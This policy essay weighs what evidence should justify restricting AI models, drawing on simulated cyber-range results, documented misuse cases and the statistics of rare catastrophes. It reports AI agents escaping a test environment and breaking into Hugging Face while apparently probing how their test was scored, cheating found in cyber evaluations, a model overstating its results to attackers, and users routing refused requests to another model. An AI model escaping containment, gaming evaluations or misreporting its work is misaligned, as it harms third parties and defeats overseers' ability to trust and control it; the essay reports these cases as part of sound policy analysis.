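Doctors also mostly want to know the average effect on patients, whereas a security official may care more about the most successful attacker. Suppose a model enables one novice in every 1,000 to succeed and makes no difference to the rest. A trial that gave the model to 77 people, as the Cambridge trial did, would have only about a 7% chance of including such a novice.

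A demonstration that a model can break into a copy of a computer system deserves more weight than an experiment on mice, which is perhaps its closest medical equivalent. Doctors distrust reasoning from mechanisms because bodies are complicated, and many drugs that ought to work don't. Computers are more predictable, so a model that can break into the copy can probably break into the original if the software and settings are the same.

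Medicine also demands randomized trials mainly to show that a treatment works. Regulators can halt a drug's testing because it harmed animals, or withdraw the drug after a series of case reports. Someone who cites medicine to justify requiring randomized evidence before restricting a model is applying the standard for proving a benefit to a danger. An advocate of waiting could reply that restricting a general-purpose technology has far larger downsides than withdrawing one drug. That may be true, but it is an argument about the consequences of a mistake, and medicine's ranking of evidence doesn't support it.

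### Cyber capability

Cybersecurity has evidence of nearly every kind. It is easy to argue that misuse is plausible, since attackers use software and models write it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) benchmarks models with "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. These tasks are closer to a real attack than a written exam is because the model has to carry out the exploit, but each one tests a single skill.

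No model could complete the expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 the model completed the six longest tasks in a related set on every attempt, even with a tight limit on computing. The tasks had become too easy to measure what the best models can do.

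AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps together. The best known is "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate intrusion that the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026. In December, AISI announced results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted attack route.

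| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
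| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The increase from three completions to six could be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, the newer one would still come out ahead by at least that much about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not, so the improvement was probably real.

The Zero Energy results are much clearer. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably higher. (An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.) Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

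AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The experts who forecast the Cambridge trial made the opposite mistake and expected models to help far more than they did. Both mistakes are reasons to test what models can do instead of relying on expert judgement.

Success on an easy range also doesn't reliably predict success on a hard one. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. But it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the harder range. A regulator who had assumed in the summer that the model could take over a hardened network would have been wrong, at least under AISI's test conditions.

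### What the simulated networks leave out

The Last Ones has about 20 machines and no active defenders. A model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and is not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

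Zero Energy fixed some of this. Its machines had automated protection, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. But it still had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though they had no login credentials.

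Other omissions may have made the test harder than attacking a real company. The simulated company had no careless employees or forgotten old systems, which attackers often exploit. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

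AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger computing budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all improve them. But scores can overstate a model's skill. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a regulator should ask how a model completed a test as well as whether it did.

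The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the public versions. But this is the right way to predict what open-weight models will do, since users can remove those models' safeguards. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because they have recently trailed the best closed models by four to six months. AISI cautioned, before the Astra results, that the measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. Kimi K3 had at least partly repeated one of those jumps by July, three months after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones.

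Real intrusions provide evidence that simulations cannot. According to Fortune, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 first escaped OpenAI's test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

The controlled uplift study is the weakest part of the cyber evidence. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker.

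### Why biology has less evidence close to harm

Researchers have tested models on virology questions, and experts have probed them for dangerous advice. Researchers have also run several planning studies and one sizeable laboratory trial. But nobody seems to have published an end-to-end demonstration of a biological attack. The working scientists whose use of Claude alarmed Anthropic may have had no harmful intent.

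A test on a simulated network can be both safe and fairly realistic, because the network can run the same software as a real one. There is no equivalent test for growing a virus, because a fully realistic demonstration would mean making the weapon. Biological work done on a computer is easier to study. In October 2026, for example, AISI published a test of whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information.

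The lack of a biological demonstration is almost no evidence that models are safe, because nobody would be allowed to perform one whether or not models were dangerous. Cyberattacks can be tested, so if models couldn't carry them out, tests on AISI's ranges would show it, as they did when GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy. A lack of attempted attacks is more informative than a lack of demonstrations, because criminals can attempt attacks without permission.

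*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that high standards of evidence make governments neglect risks that are hard to study. For example, a government that insisted on end-to-end demonstrations would probably restrict models for their cyber abilities long before it restricted them for their biological ones, even if the biological danger were greater.

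### Which evidence each demand accepts

Someone who requires observed harm accepts only harm that has been attributed to a model. An attack that the police stopped in time wouldn't count, however much the model had helped, because nobody was harmed.

The Zero Energy results don't strictly satisfy someone who requires a controlled study of uplift, because the models worked alone. But a person with no hacking skill would almost certainly fail to take over such a network alone, while the models needed only to be told the goal. It is still uncertain whether a novice could obtain a model without safeguards, get it into a network and keep it running for 15 hours.

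Researchers could test at least the middle part cheaply. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, the computing for runs with 50 novices would cost about $8,400, compared with $1.9 million for the whole Cambridge trial. Measuring the benefit to skilled hackers would be harder, because they might have succeeded without the model and only saved time by using it. Still, researchers could meet the demand for measured uplift sooner in cyber than in other fields.

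Someone who accepts a reasoned threat model can use all seven kinds of evidence, provided that every step in the model has some support beyond plausibility. For an attack on a company, Zero Energy supports the step in which an AI model takes over the network. No published result from the range shows that the AI model could get past a capable security team. That gap is serious for a bank whose staff watch its systems around the clock, but many small businesses have no such team.

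## Misuse that has been observed

In some fields there is already evidence of observed harm, although often from closed models.

There are three reasons why an incident may not prove that an AI model caused harm. Investigators may not know whether the culprit used a model, or which one (attribution), or whether the harm would have happened without it (the counterfactual). It is also possible that nobody learns of the misuse (visibility).

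### Sexual images

The evidence is clearest for sexual abuse images of children. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts are legally permitted to view such material, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that 3,443 of these were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

The total grew less than the number of videos did. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a two-year total of 15,036 images and videos, so the combined count rose by about 15% in 2025 and still images fell by about a third. IWF then assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The counts also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. They are good evidence that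 a lot of this material exists, but weaker evidence of how fast it is growing.

The Internet Watch Foundation calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders, who can adapt them and run them without any moderation. It found 202 adapted models on one dark-web forum in December 2025, and some of them reproduced the likenesses of known victims. Offenders on such forums warn one another against using cloud services, where a company might trace them.

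Here it is unusually easy to judge what would have happened without AI. Offenders shared abuse images long before AI, but IWF's analysts know many of the victims and can recognise pictures of events that never took place. Most of those pictures presumably wouldn't exist without a generator. Closed models would also have been a poor substitute for open ones, because offenders dislike cloud services.

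Older open models were already available, but IWF recorded almost no AI-generated videos until developers released several open video models in 2025. IWF says only that the wider availability of these models "may also have contributed" to the rise. Still, the timing is a reason to think that a new open release can add harm even when older models are available.

Fake sexual images of classmates and other people who never consented also do clear harm. IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain with 20 girls as victims, and a 2024 wave of deepfakes in South Korea that reached more than 200 schools and universities, as well as the military. Teenagers made up more than 80% of those arrested in South Korea, so making the images probably took little skill. These cases are harder to attribute to particular models because IWF does not say which ones the culprits used. But Kapoor and colleagues had already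 found real victims of open models adapted for this purpose.

Open image and video generators therefore meet even a standard that requires observed harm. Governments still have to choose a response. Britain has made it illegal to adapt a model to produce abuse images or to distribute such a model, but it doesn't require developers to test general-purpose models before release. The evidence is also of little help in judging open language models, whose feared harms in hacking and biology are different.

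### Break-ins by spies and criminals

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacking group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could use to check it. Some doubted that Claude had helped the hackers much, since they relied mostly on ordinary tools. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes overstated its results, for example by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

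These criticisms were fair, but later cases answer some of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026 and claims that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. It describes real victims:

- Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work.
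- Members of the same group stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force a ransom.
- A Russian-speaking espionage group took mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

Outsiders can partly check these accounts. Anthropic published technical traces for several of its cases, and Microsoft had described one of the Russian group's methods in July. Attribution is also fairly strong because the attackers' instructions to Claude passed through Anthropic's systems.

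Whether the attackers could have done the same without AI is much less certain. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with the Russian group being Midnight Blizzard, which carried out the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020 without a chatbot. ShinyHunters was also known for large thefts. Anthropic infers uplift from watching the attackers work and has no comparison group. It argues that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That seems plausible for the lone criminals, but less so for a state agency that already employs such people.

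These cases probably also meet the demand for observed harm. The agents did nearly all the work, so it would be surprising if they didn't help the criminals reach more victims, though nobody knows how many more. But advocates of open weights can fairly point out that these cases, the best-documented cyber harms, involved a closed model whose developer was monitoring it.

### An attack that nobody ordered

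In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The intrusion was harmful, but no person had misused the agents. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

The record of this incident has fewer gaps than those of the others. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. It is easy to judge what would have happened without the agents, because no human attacker was involved who might have succeeded without them.

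The attack on Hugging Face also complicates the argument about open weights for both sides. The agents ran on OpenAI's own models, so a ban on publishing weights wouldn't have prevented it. But a regulator who relied on uplift studies would have missed the danger, because those studies measure how much a model helps people, and these agents weren't helping anyone. A rule that counts only human misuse would leave the attack out, although Hugging Face was just as much a victim as if a person had carried it out.

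### Five biology cases

The hardest recent incidents to judge are the five in Anthropic's September report in which scientists' research could have supported biological weapons.

| Research | What Claude did | Possible peaceful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus that could make it more harmful | Filters blocked the original grant application; Claude later helped edit the research write-ups | Vaccines and treatments |
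| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Two of Anthropic's weakest models gave mostly clerical help | Early warning of natural pandemic strains |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Weakened viruses |
| A catalogue of venom molecules | Helped build the catalogue and software to optimise the molecules | Painkillers and antidepressants |
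| Redesigned toxins | Helped with several projects and progress reports | New medicines |

Press accounts made the cases sound more conclusive than Anthropic did. CBS News reported that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic wrote those words about tests of what its models can do. It presented the cases as evidence that people with links to "state actors of concern" get around its access controls to do research with both peaceful and harmful uses. It said it did not consider them evidence of an imminent biological threat, and it did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

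Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. It said most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable potential for harm. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, described all of them as potentially concerning.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), says it is impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research in these cases had to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens cause disease naturally somewhere in the world, and the American military studies infectious diseases too. He accepts that hiding one's identity can be a sign of a weapons programme, but scientists in countries where access is blocked might also do it just to use the best tools. To judge a project, he would want to see the researcher's publications, the source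 of funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

Critics of the demonstrated-harm standard can draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the report. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Weber wants only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable. The microbiologist Susan Monarez, who also read the report in advance, saw in it real-world evidence of bad actors covertly seeking AI's help.

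Weber's description goes further than the published evidence. Anthropic suspected government or military ties, deliberate concealment, or both in every case, according to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams. But ordinary scientists in a blocked country also have to conceal where they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of such projects belong to a weapons programme, and that 90% of weapons scientists and 60% of the others hide their identities. Learning that a researcher is hiding their identity then raises the chance of a weapons programme only from 2% to about 3%, which might justify closing an account but is far from proof.

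Stated intent to cause harm would be much stronger evidence, but the people who state it tend to be less capable. Google reported that someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). A skilled weapons scientist would be unlikely to phrase a request that way. Anthropic likewise notes that sophisticated users can make their requests look harmless.

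Outsiders also cannot check the biology cases. Combs reports in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* that a user on X complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. This is a decent reason, but without the names the public must rely on a company with a commercial interest in the conclusion. Anthropic says the safe way to offer such capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which a closed developer can run and an open-weight developer mostly can't. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, which is a weaker check than examining the underlying records. Anthropic shared findings with government authorities in the chikungunya case, so officials may be able to test at least some of its claims.

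The biology cases don't meet the demand for observed harm, because nobody was hurt and nobody has shown that the research was meant for weapons.

### What the developer can see

The developer of a closed model can scan the requests it receives, keep records and compare accounts. Anthropic found, for example, that a Chinese studio had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. The operation had reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic saw the deception only when it looked at the whole operation.

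Closed developers still miss some misuse. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their requests, and the service behind the chikungunya application used a channel covered by such an agreement. Anthropic banned the operator in May 2026, but it returned within days.

When someone downloads a model's weights, the developer may see none of their requests, because these can stay on the user's own machine, as CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Firms that host open models for others could keep records, but a person can avoid this by running a smaller model at home.

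In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, a consultant used Claude to write software for Lakana 360, a platform that Mali's intelligence service could use to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses language models on local machines to write dossiers about people, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down. Anthropic knew about the platform only because the consultant had used Claude to build it, and would probably never have learned of it if a local model had written the software.

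Anthropic also lost sight of the chikungunya researchers. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, their service sent it to another company's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which model or whether it answered.

This difference in visibility can distort a comparison between open and closed models. Suppose people misuse each kind 1,000 times a year, and that developers detect 30% of the cases involving closed models while outside investigators detect 1% of those involving open ones. The public then hears about 300 cases with closed models and ten with open ones, so closed models look 30 times as dangerous even though both are misused equally often. The bias gets worse if the people with the most to hide choose open models, as the offenders IWF describes do. A lack of reports about open models is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

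The reports contain one piece of evidence in favour of open models. The virologists and a team of Russian engineers building a swarm of attack drones went to some trouble to reach Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. They could have downloaded an open model instead, so the open models of the time were presumably less useful to them. Claude's advantage may not last, since the biology accounts date mostly from May 2026, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

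### Harms that come to light anyway

Governments can notice some harms without seeing the misuse that caused them, as an advocate of waiting can point out. An extortion gang has to contact its victim, a large outbreak of disease would be obvious, and fake images that circulate in a school usually reach the person they depict. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get intimate images taken down, had already received 420 reports of suspected fakes in 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal.

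The reply is much weaker for harms that depend on secrecy. A spy who reads a ministry's mail tries to leave no trace, and people under surveillance may never know they are being watched. The dating-app users could not tell which of their matches were real. The IWF says it cannot see a substantial proportion of AI-generated abuse material, which is on private devices and encrypted networks. Outsiders may see no sign of weapons research until someone uses the weapon.

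People can also notice a harm without learning what caused it. A hospital knows when ransomware has locked its files but probably won't learn whether an open model helped write the ransomware. Investigators might not even agree that someone caused an outbreak. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak.

For common harms, officials can partly work around this problem by tracking the total number of incidents. If ransomware attacks doubled in the months after a capable open model came out, that would be some evidence that the model contributed, even if nobody could trace a single attack to it. The rise in abuse videos after the open video releases of 2025 is evidence of this kind. Other causes could produce the same pattern, so officials would need to check for them. The method also needs enough incidents to show a trend,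 so it doesn't work for attacks so rare that most years have none.

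## Why rare catastrophes cannot be learned from by waiting for incidents

The fourth premise in the case for waiting is that misuse would appear while governments still had time to act. This largely holds for making sexual images and breaking into companies, since people have already misused models to do both. But no known attacker has killed thousands of people with a model's help in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are no mass-casualty incidents to study.

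That is good news, but it is very weak evidence about an event that might happen once a century.

### What four clean years can show

Suppose catastrophes happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of getting through n years without one is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance:

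$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no catastrophe has happened in n years, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly rate at about 3/n. After four years without a catastrophe, the limit is 0.75 catastrophes a year. At that rate, more than half of all years would have at least one. Lowering the limit to 0.01 a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

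*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient suffered during a trial. A company that tests a drug on 3,000 people without seeing a particular reaction can put the upper limit on its frequency at 1 in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients researchers studied and for how long. A mass-casualty attack would be hard to miss, so the problem with the AI record is mostly its length. Collecting a 300-year record would take 300 years, whereas a drug company can enlarge its record by recruiting more patients.

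The huge number of users doesn't lower the upper limit on the world's yearly risk. If a billion people used AI models in each of the four years, that makes four billion person-years without a catastrophe, so the upper limit is 3 in 4 billion per person per year. But if a billion people use models next year too, the limit for the whole world that year is again 0.75.

Four years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that AI models pose no risk. If models pose no risk, four such years were certain. If they pose a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of four such years was 0.99⁴, or 96%. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio of these two probabilities is the factor by which the odds of "no risk" should rise, and it is only 1.04. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely in 2022 should now be 51% confident in "no risk".

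| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Chance of four clean years | Factor favouring "no risk" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 16 |
| 10% | 66% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 96% | 1.04 |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 1.004 |

So the record is good evidence against an estimate of one catastrophe every other year, but almost no evidence against an estimate of one a century. The lower rate can still be a terrible risk, since a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people means an expected 100,000 deaths a year.

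None of this shows that the risk is 1%, because an upper limit is a poor estimate, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. In their example, 167 patients receive a new dye for medical scans and none has a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old dye caused the reaction in 0.15% of patients, and if doctors expect the new one to be similar, their best estimate after the trial is about 0.02%, some 80 times lower than the limit.

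That estimate depends heavily on what the doctors believed beforehand, and the same is true of estimates for AI. Winkler and colleagues list three starting assumptions that statisticians commonly use to represent ignorance about a probability. After four years without a catastrophe, these assumptions put the yearly chance of one at 17%, 10% and zero. With so little data, people who disagreed about the risk in 2022 have no reason to agree now.

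### When the warning comes too late

The calculation so far assumes a constant rate, which makes the clean record look like stronger evidence than it is. For most of the four years, the best models could not finish a simulated corporate intrusion. If only the last six months are informative about models like today's, the upper limit rises to six catastrophes a year, which is too high to rule out any serious estimate.

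Casper and colleagues compare AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. They write that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes rule out only a failure rate above about 28% per flight. The whole shuttle programme had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle by then, which lowers the limit to about 12%. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights before it ended in 2011. At that rate, the chance of 24 flights in a row without a loss was about 70%.

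Losses from attacks may also be heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events cause most of the total damage. Suppose, for illustration, that ten AI-assisted attacks a year each kill at least ten people. If attacks that are ten times as deadly are also ten times as rare, an attack that kills at least ten million people happens on average once every 100,000 years. If they are only about three times as rare, it happens about once a century. In the second case, these rare attacks account for most of the expected deaths, but most decades pass without one, so an estimate based on a typical decade's losses would be far too low.

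Insurers estimate heavy-tailed risks by extrapolating from many moderate losses. A few dozen attacks would probably be enough to distinguish the two cases above. But there is no such set of AI-assisted biological attacks, and even if there were, the pattern in smaller attacks might not hold for larger ones, because a contagious disease spreads by itself while a poisoned letter harms only the people who come near it.

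Astral Codex Ten's argument for waiting relies on small attacks coming before large ones, and it is partly right. Suppose small AI-assisted biological attacks happen once every five years on average and catastrophic ones once a century. The first attack is then catastrophic only about 5% of the time. If the government needs two years to respond to a small attack, the chance that a catastrophe comes before the response rises to nearly 7%, so waiting usually gives a warning under these assumptions.

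However, if small attacks are as rare as catastrophic ones, the first attack has an even chance of being catastrophic. Small attacks could be that rare if the hard part is making the agent at all, so that anyone who succeeds can cause a disaster. The calculation also depends on investigators recognising the small attack as AI-assisted, the government acting on it, and models not becoming more dangerous in the meantime.

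A warning is useful only if the government can still do something about the danger. A developer could withdraw a closed model the same day it was used in an attack, but if the model's weights were open, the government could only block later releases and strengthen other defences. Waiting for an incident is therefore a worse policy for open-weight models than for closed ones, even when both are equally dangerous.

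### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Another argument against trusting a clean record is survivorship bias. People can't find a disaster in their own past if it would have killed everyone, so the disasters they do find may be an unrepresentative sample. The best-known version comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. They let P be the chance that a catastrophe struck during some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the survivors have a catastrophe in their past is

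$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

Dividing P by this gives the factor by which survivors would underestimate the danger:

$$\frac{1-P+PQ}{Q}$$

"Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" gives the example of a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Only about 9% of the worlds where humanity survives would have such an eruption in their past, so survivors who estimated its probability from their own history would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

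When survival is certain, Q is 1 and the factor is 1, so there is no bias. An attack that killed ten million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive, so survivorship bias is almost irrelevant to the mass-casualty attacks that most of this debate is about. It could matter for a harm that ended humanity, such as an AI takeover that killed everyone. Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on natural hazards.

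The bias is disputed even for extinction. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that survivors will tend to find fewer deadly eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But he argues that their long survival is itself evidence that such eruptions are rare, and that the two effects cancel out. He imagines a Martian whose existence never depended on events on Earth. She could estimate the eruption rate from Earth's geological record in the ordinary way, and Thomas thinks an Earthling using the same record should reach the same answer.

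Critics of waiting do not need this argument. Whether or not Thomas is right, four years without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety because four years is a short time.

Ćirković and colleagues also show how to estimate a risk without relying on past disasters. Astronomers can count craters from past impacts, but they can also study the cause of future impacts by counting the asteroids that cross Earth's orbit.

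### Near misses and component failures

The best reply to the statistical argument is that other fields manage rare disasters without waiting for them. Nuclear engineering is the standard example. Nobody could run a reactor for 30,000 years to show that it melts down less than once in 10,000 years, so engineers break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, both backup generators fail one time in 200, and the operators then fail to restore cooling one time in five. The chance of a meltdown by this route is 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.2 per year, or once in 20,000 years. Engineers can estimate all three numbers from ordinary testing and experience.

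Near misses can be used to check risk estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed them since 1979, estimating how close each event at a working plant came to damaging the reactor core. If outside power and both generators failed but the operators recovered, analysts using the numbers above would estimate a 20% chance that the event could have become a meltdown. They can learn a lot from a few such events without a meltdown occurring.

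Each part of this analysis has a counterpart for AI-assisted attacks:

| At a nuclear plant | For an AI-assisted attack | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| How often outside power fails | How often people seriously attempt such an attack | Terrorism databases and developers' misuse reports |
| How often a generator fails when tested | How often a model gets someone through a difficult step | Uplift trials and simulated networks |
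| How often operators recover in time | How often defenders or police stop the attack | Very little; AISI's networks had no security team |
| An outage in which only the last safeguard worked | A plot stopped late, or an agent that escaped its test environment | The attack on Hugging Face and a few other disclosures |

Past biological attacks provide some data for the first row. The database that Mouton and colleagues used lists 36 attacks in 50 years, none of which caused a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe is about 8% per attack, or 6% per year. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, so the failure of its biological attacks is some evidence that the later steps are hard.

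Nearly all these attackers worked without AI, so an analyst has to adjust the figures. If one attack in 100 would have become a catastrophe, which is consistent with 36 failures, the yearly risk was about 0.7%. If models doubled both the number of attempts and their chance of success, the risk would rise to about 3%.

Estimates like this are rough because errors in the steps multiply. If an analyst could be wrong by a factor of three about each of four steps, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction, though a factor of about nine is more realistic if the errors are independent, because they would partly cancel. The steps may also fail together. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators. A model that helps an attacker plan, obtain materials and troubleshoot would similarly raise several probabilities at once. Unlike equipment failures,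 attacks also target the weakest defence.

Even a rough analysis is much more informative than four years without an incident, and it shows researchers which step to study next. If defenders stop most attacks, for instance, a model's skill at planning matters less.

People also have to act on the warnings. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights, and some argued against launching Challenger in the cold, but managers launched it anyway.

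The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) uses similar reasoning to defend acting before the first disaster. It notes that geologists were reasonably confident Mount St. Helens would erupt in 1980, although it had been quiet for more than a century, and asserts that the FBI had the intelligence it needed months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. These examples show that experts can sometimes foresee a disaster without statistics about it. But both disasters happened, and a fair test would also count the warnings that no disaster followed. The geologists also knew from other volcanoes roughly what the signs meant, whereas nobody yet knows how often an escaped agent or a blocked account leads to something worse.

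An official who restricts a model because of component tests and near misses has accepted a reasoned threat model and is no longer waiting for observed harm. Advocates of waiting can therefore use such findings to defend a demand for evidence, but not a demand that the evidence be real-world harm.

### Sunstein's objection to precaution

A critic of the expected-loss argument can reply that a small probability of a vast harm could justify almost anything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known version of this objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The strong form of the precautionary principle places the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. A group of environmentalists and scientists endorsed something close to this in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration.

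Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so applying the principle consistently would forbid them all. He thinks it seems useful only because people look at some risks and ignore others. They fear losses more than they value equal gains, they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and they neglect how unlikely a frightening outcome is.

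The objection applies directly to open weights. Suppose someone claims that withholding a model creates a 1% yearly chance that scientists will fail to stop a natural pandemic that kills ten million people. That is also 100,000 expected deaths a year, which exactly balances the argument for restriction, so a calculation with invented probabilities can support either conclusion.

Cautious assumptions can also backfire by making a danger look smaller. Winkler and colleagues found this in their own lives when Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Cautiously assuming the highest plausible rate of false alarms would have put the chance that she was ill at 1.8%, while their best estimate of that rate put it at 5.3%.

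The most direct of several good answers to Sunstein is to compare the risks on both sides by the same standard of evidence. Researchers have tested some of the steps in the attack. The pandemic claim holds only if the open model would make the decisive difference and scientists couldn't get equivalent help from a closed one. If the evidence for those conditions is weaker, the two numbers shouldn't cancel. In cyber defence, however, Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is real evidence of a benefit that a restriction might remove.

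A government can also adopt a weaker principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This permits action without requiring it, and a government must still consider what the action costs.

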